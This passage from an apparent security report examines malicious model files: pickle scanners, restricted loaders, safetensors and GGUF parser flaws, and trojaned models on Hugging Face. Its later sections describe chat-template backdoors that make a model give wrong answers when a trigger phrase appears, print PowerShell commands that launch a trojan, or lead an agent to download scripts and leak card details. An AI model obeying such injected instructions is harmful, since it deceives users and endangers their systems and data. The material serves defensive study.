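In the photo-app case, the developer's decision to turn the option on is evidence of how carefully the firm acted, and a court may ask whether anyone there read the files. The decision does not show that the customers accepted the risk, because they never saw the option and had no reason to visit the model's page, where any warning would have been.

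## Scanners and restricted loaders

A firm that wants to use a stranger's pickle file can scan it for signs of malicious code or open it with a restricted loader. A scanner reports what it finds, and the user then decides whether to open the file. A restricted loader lets every pickle file call only the functions on a list, regardless of what the file contains or who made it.

If a scanner misses a payload, the payload runs when the user opens the file, whereas a restricted loader with too short an allowlist blocks some harmless models, which is annoying but does no damage.

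### How scanners examine a file

The simplest scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and check the name of every function the file would import against a list of forbidden ones. Such a scanner would find print in the greeting example and exec in the file that deletes everything on the disk. Picklescan, which JFrog says Hugging Face built with Microsoft, works this way. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the hub displays the imports beside each pickle file and highlights any that look suspicious.

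Checking the names of a file's functions against a list of dangerous ones is fast, and it is safe for the scanner because nothing in the file runs. But Python and its add-on libraries contain far more functions than anyone has checked, and the scanner misses any dangerous function that isn't on the list. Hugging Face does not audit Python packages for safety, maintains its lists on a "best-effort" basis, and tells users that the scan is "not 100% foolproof". A scanner can also flag a powerful function that a model uses for a good reason, because a function's name is little guide to its purpose in a particular file.

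Other scanners, including Casey and colleagues' ModelTracer, open the file on an isolated machine and record the system operations it triggers, such as starting a program or connecting to another computer. ModelTracer can catch a payload that reaches a dangerous operation through an unfamiliar function, but it still needs a list of operations to treat as suspicious. Running every file also takes more computing power than reading it, and the test would probably miss a payload that activates only under certain conditions, like the one in the photo-app case. A scanner that reads the file's instructions might still detect that it imports exec.

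### The scanners Hugging Face uses

*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) lists five scanners that Hugging Face uses: Picklescan, ClamAV, VirusTotal, Guardian and one from JFrog. OpenCSG uses a closed-source scanner named Gentel, though Siddiq and colleagues had found no documented malware scanning there in October 2025.

Cisco has announced that ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, can detect dangerous code in common pickle-based model files. Hugging Face's page on pickle scanning, which describes ClamAV as unable to detect pickle attacks, is out of date. VirusTotal, a service that passes files to dozens of antivirus engines, added its results to the hub's file pages in October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025).

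Guardian and JFrog's scanner analyse the code in a model file more closely. Guardian, made by the security firm Protect AI, examines the paths that execution could take through a pickle file, according to the firm's *4M Models Scanned*. JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false alarms. It analyses what any code it finds would do because, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog notes, code inside model weights is not always malicious.

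The hub shows the result of each scan as a badge beside the file. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* warns that a file with no badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have ended in an error. If a scan finds an unsafe file, the hub posts a warning on the repository and advises the owner to remove the file. That advice is of little use when the owner is the attacker, and a developer whose script downloads the model by name may never see the warning.

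Security firms are sceptical of these labels. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* cautions that some models marked dangerous on Hugging Face are harmless and that some malicious models are not marked. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) claims that people who download models from public hubs have "little to no protection". Both firms make their own scanners. JFrog's claim fits the test results described below. Trail of Bits' claim seems too strong, since even a simple scanner catches most of the malicious files that researchers have collected.

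### What a large scan found

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes MalHug, a scanning system used to examine 705,991 models on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug extracts code from pickle files and Keras Lambda layers without running it, then traces how data moves through the code. Code that reads the computer's environment variables or sends a web request may be innocent, but code that puts those variables into a request is probably stealing them. MalHug also searches for known suspicious patterns, and experienced researchers reviewed its findings by hand.

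Over three months, the team identified 91 malicious models, 76 of them pickle-based and 15 with malicious Lambda layers. Some opened reverse shells. One account had published ten models that connected to addresses in several countries, although it had labelled them for research use and warned people not to download them. The 91 seem to include other demonstrations by researchers, so not all of them were attempts to cause harm.

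The study also shows that scanning for a list of names can produce many false alarms. Hugging Face's scanner labelled getattr, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name, as unsafe. An attacker could use it to reach something dangerous. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of getattr in pickle models, none of them malicious, compared with 27 uses of exec and 23 of eval. Removing getattr from the list would eliminate nearly all these alarms, but an attacker could then use it without triggering one.

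MalHug also began by filtering for functions and instructions that its developers considered unsafe. It would have missed an attack that used none of them, so its count of 91 is a minimum.

### Two models that Picklescan missed

In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that Picklescan had not flagged, and named the technique nullifAI. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*, the payload opened a reverse shell, and in at least one of the models it first checked which operating system it was running on. Screenshots suggest that the repositories had been online for more than eight months.

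Picklescan hit an error while reading the files and did not report the dangerous functions in them. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* reports that ReversingLabs alerted Hugging Face on 20 January. Hugging Face quickly removed the models and changed Picklescan to handle such files better. Karlo Zanki, who analysed the models for ReversingLabs, argued that lists of forbidden functions cannot keep up as attackers change their methods.

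Zanki thought the models were probably a trial of a new technique rather than an active attack. PyTorch's ordinary load function could not open them as published, which would have protected many people who tried to load them. Still, a working reverse shell is not a harmless demonstration. A firm that relies on a scanner should treat an error as a failed check. Otherwise, it treats a file the scanner could not read as if the scanner had found it clean.

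### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. Suppose a scanner checks the 705,991 models in the MalHug study. It detects all 91 malicious models and wrongly flags only 1% of the remaining 705,900. That makes 91 true alarms and about 7,059 false ones, so the share of alarms that are true is:

91 ÷ (91 + 7,059) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3%

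For half the alarms to be true, the scanner could flag no more than about one clean model in 7,800.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common malicious models are. About 133,000 of the repositories were empty, and leaving them out raises the share to 1.6%. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 145,000 new uploads in spring 2026, and at that rate the share would be 2.8%. If MalHug had missed nine out of every ten malicious models, the share would be about 11%. In all three cases, most alarms would be false.

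An alarm is still useful because, in the first calculation, it raises the chance that a model is malicious from about one in 7,800 to one in 79. A firm choosing a model for its app can pick another one, but the hub would have to investigate thousands of alarms or remove thousands of harmless models. Hugging Face has also grown since then. Düzgün counted 3,273,389 public model repositories in November 2026, and at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a scan of all of them would flag more than 32,000 harmless ones.

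### PyTorch's weights-only loader

A restricted loader avoids this problem because nobody has to decide which files are malicious. PyTorch introduced one, the weights-only unpickler, in version 1.13 in November 2022, but developers had to turn it on. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice to developers, called the ordinary pickle loader "inherently unsafe" and cited a recent attack on large clusters by an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The weights-only loader has been the default since version 2.6, announced on 29 January 2025 (PyTorch, 2025).

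The loader's short list covers the PyTorch functions that ordinary models need. It includes neither print nor exec, so a file that tries to import either fails to load. In the first variant of the photo-app case, the loader would have stopped a payload that used exec, even if every scanner had missed it and its trigger date was still weeks away.

Some harmless models need functions that are not on the list. Kellas and colleagues were able to examine 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function that the weights-only loader refuses by default. People downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Only 36 functions caused all the refusals, and many came from widely used libraries such as NumPy, which handles numerical arrays.

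If PyTorch's restricted loader rejects a model, the developer can add the missing functions to the list of allowed ones, but has to work out which are safe. Turning the restriction off is easier, and some libraries do this without asking the user. Flair, a library for analysing text, turned it off because its models need functions that aren't on the list. A developer who loads a model through such a library isn't protected by the default restriction, even with the latest version of PyTorch.

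The scanner may not help them much either. One Flair model with over a million downloads carried a warning on Hugging Face about suspicious imports. Kellas and colleagues had to review the model's operations and then read Flair's source code before concluding that it was harmless. Few users would do that for every model. A software firm should at least find out whether the library it uses has turned the restriction off.

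### How PickleBall writes a list for each library

PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, replaces PyTorch's general list of allowed functions with one for each type of model. The program a model's author used to train and save it is rarely public, but the library that defines the model usually is. So PickleBall reads the library's source code, without using the untrusted model, to work out which functions are needed to rebuild a model of that type.

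Suppose a model contains the tensor described earlier, whose `__reduce__` method names a function that reads weights. PickleBall starts with the model's class. The class has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall adds it to a list of permitted imports and puts the types of its parts, including the tensor, in a queue. The tensor does have a `__reduce__` method, so when PickleBall examines it, it permits the function named there and queues the types of the function's arguments. It repeats this process until the queue is empty, examining each class only once. Nothing in the library needs `exec` to rebuild the model, so PickleBall never adds `exec` to the list.

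PickleBall produces two lists, one of what a file may import and a much shorter one of what it may call. For Flair, the import list has 1,186 entries and the call list has 62. The models in the test used at most 34 of the allowed imports and six of the allowed calls, so the lists are broader than they need to be.

The analysis can also fail to permit a harmless import, because Python lets programs add parts to an object after creating it. When a file tries to import something that isn't permitted, PickleBall therefore substitutes an inactive placeholder and continues loading. It raises a security error only if the program later tries to use the placeholder, so a model that contains unused records from its training can still load. The placeholder also stops attacks that replace one of the model's methods with a forbidden function for the app to call later.

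The method assumes that the library itself is not malicious. Kellas and colleagues also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries they tested before PickleBall could analyse it properly.

### How the tools compared

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall, the weights-only loader and two scanners on 252 benign and 84 malicious models. They counted a benign model as loaded by PickleBall only if it produced the same output for a test input as it did when loaded without restrictions. ModelScan, like Picklescan, looks for forbidden functions without running the file.

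| Tool | Type | Benign models flagged or blocked | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner that reads the file | 16 of 252 (6.3%) | 9 of 84 (10.7%) |
| ModelTracer | Scanner that runs the file | 0 of 252 | 40 of 84 (47.6%) |
| Weights-only loader | Loader with one general list | 95 of 252 (37.7%) | 0 of 84 |
| PickleBall | Loader with a list for each library | 51 of 252 (20.2%) | 0 of 84 |

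PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the benign models and blocked every malicious one. ModelScan missed nine malicious models, five of which used functions that were not on its list of unsafe functions. ModelTracer's list of suspicious operations leaves out reading and writing files, so it could miss an attack on a user's photographs.

These results probably overstate how well the scanners work. Of the 84 malicious models, 82 came from earlier projects that found them by scanning Hugging Face, and one of those projects, MalHug, used ModelScan's code for its first round of filtering. These 82 therefore could not include malicious models that no scanner had found. Kellas and colleagues built the other two to get past scanners.

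Because malicious models are rare, ModelScan's error rates would make most of its alarms false. The MalHug study counted about 362,600 pickle-based models and found 76 malicious ones. At the error rates measured in the ModelScan test, the scanner would correctly flag about 68 of these and wrongly flag about 23,000 benign models, so only 0.3% of its alarms would be true. This estimate is rough because the benign models in the test were not a random sample of the hub.

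The loaders' success depended heavily on the library. The weights-only loader opened every benign model from 12 of the 16 libraries and none from the other four, which were Flair, the audio library PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO. PickleBall opened 46 of the 95 models from these four, but it failed on two speech models that the weights-only loader could open. It opened only 19 of 63 YOLO models, mostly because the files referred to the same functions by inconsistent names.

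Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to produce the lists for a library, and only has to repeat this when the library changes. Enforcing the lists added an average of 2.6% to loading time, with a median delay of less than half a millisecond. But Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with a pickle machine written in Python, which is slower than the one written in C. Users who normally load models with the C version would see a larger slowdown, though probably still a small one.

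### What restricted loaders still allow

A restricted loader controls which functions a file can call, but the file's author still chooses their order and arguments. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that did harm by combining permitted functions through PickleBall or PyTorch's weights-only loader, but they did not rule one out. In July 2026, Pradhan and colleagues showed that malicious files could evade the weights-only loader and the scanners they tested.

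The weights-only loader can also have bugs. NIST's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), an entry in the American government's catalogue of security flaws, describes one that let a crafted file corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run an attacker's code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw, so a firm that turned the loader on in 2025 and never updated PyTorch would still be exposed.

A firm can restrict the program around the loader as well as the loader itself. The photo app needs permission to move and delete files, but the part that opens the model does not. The firm could run that part as a separate process that receives copies of the pictures and has no access to the customer's disk. A payload that got past the loader would then have to break out of that process to delete the originals.

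## Formats that store only numbers

A safetensors file holds numbers, a description of them, and the length of that description. It has no place to name a function, so nobody has to decide correctly which functions it may call, as someone must for a restricted loader.

### The layout of a safetensors file

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes a safetensors file as having three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header, which is JSON text listing each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file holds the tensors' values, packed end to end.

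Suppose a model has a single tensor named "test", with two rows and two columns, which holds 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 32-bit numbers. Its header is:

```
{"test":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

"F32" is the code for 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take four bytes each, so this tensor's four numbers take 16 bytes. The offsets count from the start of the data, not the start of the file, so the tensor begins at byte 0 and ends just before byte 16. The header text is 60 bytes long, and the saving program adds four spaces to make its length a multiple of eight, so that the numbers after it start at a convenient position in memory.

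| Position in the file | Length | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes 0–7 | 8 bytes | The number 64, the length of the padded header |
| Bytes 8–71 | 64 bytes | The header text and four spaces |
| Bytes 72–87 | 16 bytes | The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 |

The whole file is 8 + 64 + 16 = 88 bytes long. A real model has the same structure with many more tensors. The header can also hold notes, such as the name of the library that saved the model, but only as plain text.

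Because the header comes first, a program can find one tensor and load it without reading the others. Hugging Face reports that this cut the time to load BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight graphics processors from ten minutes to 45 seconds. Faster loading gives developers a reason to switch formats apart from security.

### What the loader checks

The loader checks that the header and the data agree before it passes any tensor to a program. Its source code is on docs.rs, a documentation site for software written in the Rust programming language.

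| Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The header is at most 100 million bytes long and ends inside the file | A false length that makes the program process an enormous header or read past the end of the file |
| The header is valid JSON, and each number type is one of 20 known types | Misreading other data as a description of tensors |
| Each tensor starts exactly where the previous one ends | Gaps that could hide data, and overlaps that could exhaust the computer's memory |
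| The shape and number type give the same size as the offsets | Reading too much or too little data for a tensor |
| The last tensor ends at the last byte of the file | Hidden data after the tensors, and incomplete downloads |

Overlaps are dangerous because a small file could describe thousands of tensors that all point to the same block of numbers, and a program that copied the block for each tensor would run out of memory. One of the loader's tests uses a file with ten tensors that point to the same 16 bytes, which the loader must reject.

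The size check multiplies the dimensions by the size of each number. In the example, 2 × 2 × 32 bits is 128 bits, or 16 bytes, which matches the offsets. An attacker could choose dimensions so large that the result doesn't fit in the space the computer uses to store it. The stored value would then start again from zero, as a three-digit counter shows 004 for 1,004, and a huge tensor would seem tiny. The loader checks each multiplication for this overflow and rejects the file if it occurs.

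The last check adds the sizes of the three parts and compares the total with the size of the file. If someone appended a single byte to the example, the file would be 89 bytes long but the header would account for only 88, so the loader would reject it. The loader would also reject the file if two bytes were missing.

The code does not enforce one rule in the documentation, that the header must begin with an opening brace. The developers left the check switched off, with a note about adding it in version 0.4.0, which was released long ago. The omission matters little, since valid JSON allows only blank space before the brace.

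### What "safe" means here

Hugging Face calls a format safe if someone can use a randomly downloaded file and expect it not to run arbitrary code. Opening a safetensors file runs only the loader's own functions, which are the same for every file, and none chosen by the file's author. The author chooses only names, types, shapes, notes and numbers, which the loader treats as data, so naming a tensor "exec" doesn't run anything.

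Safety depends on the loader as well as the format. If an attacker renames a pickle file "model.safetensors", the safetensors loader will reject it, but an app that passes the file to an unrestricted pickle loader will still run the malicious code.

A bug in the safetensors loader could also let a crafted file do something the format does not allow. A short program leaves less room for such bugs. Hugging Face's documentation lists about 400 lines of code for safetensors and 210,000 for HDF5, the older format that Keras still opens. The main safetensors source file has since grown to almost 900 lines, not counting its tests, but it is still far smaller than HDF5's code.

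The guarantee covers one file, not the rest of the repository, so safe weights would not have protected users from the flaws in Diffusers that Mascellino reported. It also does not cover the model's behaviour. The loader does not check that the values are ordinary numbers, so a file can contain infinities or "not a number" values, which would make the model useless.

In the photo-app case, accepting only safetensors weights would have stopped the pickle payload but not the payloads in the custom model code or the chat template.

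### The 2023 audit

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI hired Trail of Bits to test the safetensors library before they made it their default. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes the review, which two consultants carried out in one week of March 2023. They read the code, ran automated analysers and wrote tests that generated random tensors, saved them and checked that the loader returned the same values.

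They reported ten problems and rated none as high severity. Three were medium, three were low, three were for information only, and they could not determine the severity of the tenth.

The safetensors loader accepted extra data after the last tensor, so an attacker could build a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. For example, Keras's own format is a ZIP archive, which programs can open even if other data comes before it. An attacker could append a Keras model to a safetensors file, so that one program loaded the harmless tensors and another loaded the Keras model. To demonstrate this, Dahlgren and colleagues made the PDF of their report double as a ZIP archive containing four such files. Hugging Face responded by adding the check that the tensors fill the file exactly.

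The other two medium-severity problems were a size calculation that could overflow and a shortage of tests with malicious files. Hugging Face fixed the calculation and added tests. By late April, Trail of Bits counted nine of the ten problems as resolved. The tenth was that the loader accepts tensors with no numbers in them. Hugging Face had to keep allowing these because PyTorch and other libraries produce them.

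"Resolved" sometimes meant only that Hugging Face had documented the problem. For example, when a JSON header listed the same tensor name twice, Hugging Face's loader rejected it, but other programs kept the first entry or the last. A scanner might therefore check one set of tensors while an app loaded another from the same file. Hugging Face changed the documentation to forbid repeated names, but it cannot make other developers follow the rule. Dahlgren and colleagues had also suggested replacing JSON in the next version and starting each file with a signature and a version number, but the format still has none of these changes.

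EleutherAI's summary said the audit found no critical flaw that led to arbitrary code execution, which is true of the safetensors loader. But the problem of undetermined severity was in a conversion script supplied with the library. The script opened PyTorch files with the unrestricted pickle loader to convert them to safetensors, so a malicious file could run any code on the machine doing the conversion.

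The audit is good evidence that the basic design works, but two people did it in one week, using the code as it stood in March 2023. Hugging Face has since added number types smaller than one byte, which complicate the size calculations. EleutherAI acknowledges that nobody can prove there are no flaws.

### Who governs safetensors now

Since 8 April 2026, safetensors has belonged to the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation holds the trademark and the code repository and oversees the project's governance. Nvidia should therefore not gain ownership of the format through its purchase of Hugging Face.

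Day-to-day control has changed less. Hugging Face's two main developers still lead the project and sit on its steering committee, although outsiders now have a documented way to become maintainers. Existing files work as before.

The developers are also working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself may use safetensors to save models. This could matter more than the change of owner, because PyTorch's standard save function is a main reason people still produce pickle files.

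### GGUF and the flaws in its parsers

GGUF also stores data rather than instructions, but it holds more kinds of data. The specification, which ggml publishes with its library for running models, requires each file to begin with the letters "GGUF" and a version number, two of the features that Trail of Bits wanted for safetensors. The file then gives the number of tensors and the number of settings, followed by the settings themselves. Each setting has a name, a type and a value, which can be a number, text or a list, including a list of lists. The rest of the file contains the tensors' names, shapes, types and positions, then padding, and finally the weights.

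The 2×2 tensor from the earlier example would need slightly more space. If the file has one setting, which gives the model's design as "llama", everything before the weights takes 113 bytes. Padding brings this to 128, the next multiple of 32, and the 16 bytes of weights follow.

The GGUF layout does not make the loader call a function chosen by the file's author. The chat template is a script, but it does not run while the loader reads the weights. GGUF files can also carry extra data after the last tensor, and Düzgün found a Windows program hidden there. The safetensors loader would have rejected a file with this extra data.

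Most known problems with opening GGUF files come from bugs in the parser, the part of the loader that reads the file's structure. The best-known parser is part of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. It is written in C++, which generally lets a program write outside the memory it has reserved. An attacker who controls what the program writes there may be able to make it run their code.

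OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, describes an overflow of this type in llama.cpp's parser. A crafted file could make the program read and write outside its reserved memory. The entry rates the flaw 8.9 out of 10, on the assumption that an attack needs no action by the user. That assumption fits a server that loads models automatically better than a person who has to choose and open a file.

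The fix was incomplete. *CVE-2026-27940 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes another overflow in the same function. The parser reserved too little memory and then wrote at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of it. Build 8146 of llama.cpp fixed this.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes a third overflow, published in March 2026, in the function that calculates a tensor's size. An attacker could choose dimensions that made the function return four megabytes for a tensor that needed exabytes (an exabyte is a trillion megabytes). The program could then write past the end of the reserved memory, which might let the attacker run code. Build 7824 fixed the flaw.

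The safetensors auditors had found nearly the same mistake in 2023, but its consequences were milder. Safetensors is written in Rust, which stops a program that tries to read or write outside the correct block of memory. A malicious safetensors file could therefore crash the program, whereas a malicious GGUF file might let an attacker take control of it. The programming language probably explains more of this difference than the file layout does.

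Later reports suggest that more flaws remained. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), from May, lists several in the C++ parser and a separate Python parser, ranging from reading outside reserved memory to using up all available memory. The advisory does not name its author, so it is weaker evidence than the catalogue entries. Underhill's *DEF CON 34* (2026) reports that researchers presented ten flaws in llama.cpp, including critical memory errors, at the DEF CON security conference in August. Some of the ten may not involve opening a model file, because llama.cpp also runs models and can answer requests over a network.

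These flaws are bugs in the parser, not code carried in the file, so updating llama.cpp fixes them in llama.cpp. Other programs, such as Ollama and LM Studio, also open GGUF files, and a firm that builds one of them into its product has to find out which version of the parser that program contains.

### Converting a pickle file

To convert a pickle file to safetensors, a program has to open it, collect the tensors and write them to a new file. If the pickle file contains a payload and the program uses an unrestricted loader, the payload runs on the computer doing the conversion, even though the new file cannot contain the payload's function calls.

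Trail of Bits recommended that the conversion script use PyTorch's weights-only loader if possible. At the time, Hugging Face instead added a warning and a confirmation prompt. The auditors had left the problem's severity undetermined because they did not know whether the script ran on the hub or how it was protected there.

HiddenLayer later found that the conversion service on Hugging Face was open to attack. Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* reports that an attacker could hijack any model that users submitted for conversion. The attacker could also use the service to send malicious changes to any repository on the hub.

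Such a service is an attractive target because it opens strangers' files and produces files that other people trust. Repository owners still had to approve a proposed change, but they might not look closely at one from Hugging Face's own service.

A firm can more safely convert a file itself by using a restricted loader on a machine with no stored passwords or network connection, then copying out only the safetensors file. This isolation protects the firm's other computers, but a payload that got past the loader could still change the weights before the conversion program saved them.

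Converting a model to safetensors need not change any of its numbers, so a second person can repeat the conversion and compare the results. This is harder with GGUF, because repackagers often compress the weights at the same time. The GGUF specification allows for such differences, which people are supposed to record in the file, but a malicious repackager can record something false.

Repositories often keep the old pickle file alongside the safetensors version. EleutherAI explains that Transformers loads the safetensors version if the safetensors library is installed. Other software may still load the pickle file, so a firm should delete it from its own copy of the repository.

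### Why some models cannot move

Safetensors can store a model only if tensors and a little text are enough to describe it. Many traditional machine-learning models are made of decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions. A developer could convert a tree into arrays of numbers, but would also have to write and maintain code to rebuild the tree from them, which isn't necessary with pickle.

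The same problem affects some neural networks. The Flair models that PyTorch's weights-only loader blocked, for example, contain objects from the Flair library as well as tensors. To convert them, someone would have to separate the weights from these objects and change Flair to rebuild the objects. The library's maintainers could do this, but a user who downloads one model usually cannot. Some models also have to work with old software that reads only pickle, and others are no longer maintained.

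Even after a model is converted to safetensors, using it may still require running its author's code. The program that opens the file has to rebuild the model, and if the design is unusual, it needs the author's custom model code to do so.

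## Harmful content that a safe format still carries

A safetensors or GGUF file does not let an attacker make the loader call a function of their choice. The file or its repository can still contain three kinds of harmful content, which differ in what must happen before they cause damage.

| Content | Example | What turns it into damage |
|---|---|---|
| Code that the loader executes | A function call in a pickle file, or custom model code | The user opens the file or agrees to trust the code |
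| Instructions that steer the model or its user | A sentence that a chat template adds to the model's input | The model obeys, and an app or a person acts on its output |
| Inert bytes | A program stored at the end of a file or among the weights | Another program, or a person, extracts the bytes and starts them |

A format that stores only numbers keeps executable code out of the weights file, but not out of the custom model code beside it.

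The format's guarantee covers only what the loader does, so it doesn't protect against steering instructions in a template. The loader handles a poisoned template the same way as a harmless one, and in both cases the template engine assembles text. Any harm comes later, when a person or program acts on the model's answer.

A format that stores only data can still carry malware as inert bytes. Its layout rules can forbid unused space, as those of safetensors do, but they can't exclude malware stored in place of trained weights, because a few bytes of malware can also form a valid number.

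### Five malicious models on Hugging Face

On 27 November 2026, Düzgün reported attacks that used steering instructions and inert bytes, and none of the attacks needed the loader to execute anything. Düzgün had run the scan the day before for the Malspark project. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the scan covered 3,273,389 repositories, of which 226,310 held GGUF files. The five malicious models therefore amount to about one in every 45,000 GGUF repositories.

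An account named Mir2k published two GGUF files that each ended with a trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of a Windows computer. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts of a GGUF file that its header points to, so the trojan didn't affect how the models loaded or answered. The files' chat templates were clean when Mir2k uploaded them on 22 and 24 November, but the account replaced both templates on 26 November. The new templates added a hidden instruction for the model to begin every reply with a line for the user to run in PowerShell, a Windows tool for typing commands. Running that line would extract the trojan from the model file already on the user's disk and start it.

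Anyone who read the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. ThreatRoundup notes that people who downloaded the models before the change have the trojan but not the instruction that activates it. A firm that had pinned the version it tested would not have received the new template either, but it would still have had malware on its disk.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model and aimed them at security specialists. The words "What is" trigger an instruction in their template for an AI agent to download and run a script. The script was on a website, so the files contained no hidden program. Düzgün could not retrieve the script, so nobody outside the attack knows what it would have done. It could run only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands.

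Faisal reports that Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy. On 29 November, KIberblick found a copy of one of timdedid's models still available from Ollama, where its page showed 173 downloads.

### What the download count and the scan leave out

The two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads and the three timdedid models for the other 482. A Mir2k download could infect a computer only if it included the later template and someone then ran the suggested command on Windows. Many users would have found it odd that every answer began with a command, and nobody knows how many ran it.

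The number of people affected could exceed 2,428, the download count that Düzgün and Faisal both treat as a ceiling. The count had reached 2,807 by 28 November, although researchers who had read about the models may have caused part of the increase. It also leaves out the copy on Ollama, and one download can serve a whole company if somebody puts the file on a shared server. In other cases, the count may be inflated from the start. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the fake OpenAI release reached its suspicious total within 18 hours.

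The scan looked for suspicious chat templates and for data after the last tensor. Its timing was lucky because Mir2k switched the templates on the same day, and a scan on 25 November would have found only the hidden trojans. The scan also could not cover private repositories, other hubs, or models that their owners had already removed. More importantly, neither sign appears when the harmful content is in the weights. Düzgün's free tool can rebuild a GGUF file without the extra data, but it does not remove anything an attacker has put in the weights.

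An earlier survey shows that a scanner's results depend on which part of a file it reads. In *Trust at Inference Time*, a post for the software company Splunk, Hodgkinson examined the templates of about 156,000 GGUF models that were on Hugging Face in January 2026. After removing duplicates, Hodgkinson had roughly 50 templates worth reading and found nothing malicious in them. Hodgkinson called template poisoning a "plausible but currently unexploited risk", a fair conclusion at the time. But to save bandwidth, Hodgkinson had fetched only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, so the survey would have missed a trojan at the end of a large model.

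The hub's own virus scan has a similar gap because, as KIberblick points out, it covers only files smaller than 2 gigabytes. Judging by its name, one of the Mir2k models has nine billion weights, which would take up 2.25 gigabytes even at two bits each. In Düzgün's tests, antivirus engines and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files.

### How reliably poisoned templates work

The firm Pillar Security described poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025, more than a year before Düzgün found them in real attacks. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how well such templates work in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. They added fewer than ten lines to each template and did not change the model's weights. When a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message, the template put an extra instruction at the top of the model's input. Otherwise it produced exactly the same text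 as the original template.

They tested 18 models from seven families. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: with a clean or a poisoned template, and with or without the trigger phrase, "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the poisoned template and the phrase were both present, and changed by less than two percentage points when only one was. The errors were hard to spot; for example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him to become a doctor, when the right answer was a priest.

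In a second test, the models were instructed to include the attacker's web address in their answers. On average, this worked 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment, and 67% when the model had to encode it. Fogel and colleagues also ran three of the models on four different programs for running language models, including llama.cpp and Ollama, and the success rates differed by less than 5% on average. This is expected because all four programs fill in the template before the model starts.

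The photo app resembles an agent more than a question-answering service, because it acts on what the model writes. AgentDojo is a set of test tasks for agents, such as handling bank payments and travel bookings. With the trigger present, the attacker achieved their goal in 69% of cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen's low figure to its long reasoning rather than to any safety property, because it often ran out of space or concentrated on the user's task. That seems a little harsh, since for the user, a model that keeps to its task has resisted the attack, whatever the cause.

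In another test, an unmodified web-browsing agent made purchases in a mock shop. In all four trials with the trigger, it sent the customer's name, address and card details to the attacker's server, then completed the purchase normally.

Existing defences did little to stop the attack, because they look for malicious instructions in incoming material such as emails and web pages, and the template places its instruction above all of that material. On another set of tasks, one defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary work. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the poisoned models that Fogel and colleagues uploaded, because the scanners look for malware and unsafe code, and the templates contained neither.

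Until an update in 2024, the Python version of llama.cpp processed templates in an unrestricted engine, so a crafted template could run programs on the computer. The update doesn't stop a template from steering the model with an added sentence, because adding sentences is a template's normal function.

Defenders can read templates, which makes tampering easier to find. A firm can compare the template in a GGUF file with the one the model's original developer published, or set its software to use a copy the firm has reviewed. Checking templates on a large scale also seems feasible, because Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates in Hugging Face's 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. A small team could read that many in a few weeks. Fogel and colleagues still consider large-scale comparison impractical, because many organisations change templates for good reasons. Attackers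 could respond to checks by uploading many harmless variants, and a skilled attacker could disguise the added lines, but reading each new template once would still catch crude cases like the two November campaigns. When Fogel and colleagues published their results, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio had committed to a fix.

### Programs hidden among the weights

Mir2k put its trojan after the weights, where a simple comparison of lengths reveals it. Researchers had already shown that a program can also be stored inside the weights, most famously in *EvilModel* (Wang, Liu and Cui, 2021).

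A weight usually takes up four bytes. The first byte sets its sign and approximate size, and the other three make it more precise. Wang and colleagues kept the first byte within the normal range and used the other three to store pieces of malware. They worked on AlexNet, an image-recognition network made up of units called neurons. In the layer they chose, each neuron has 4,096 weights and can therefore hold:

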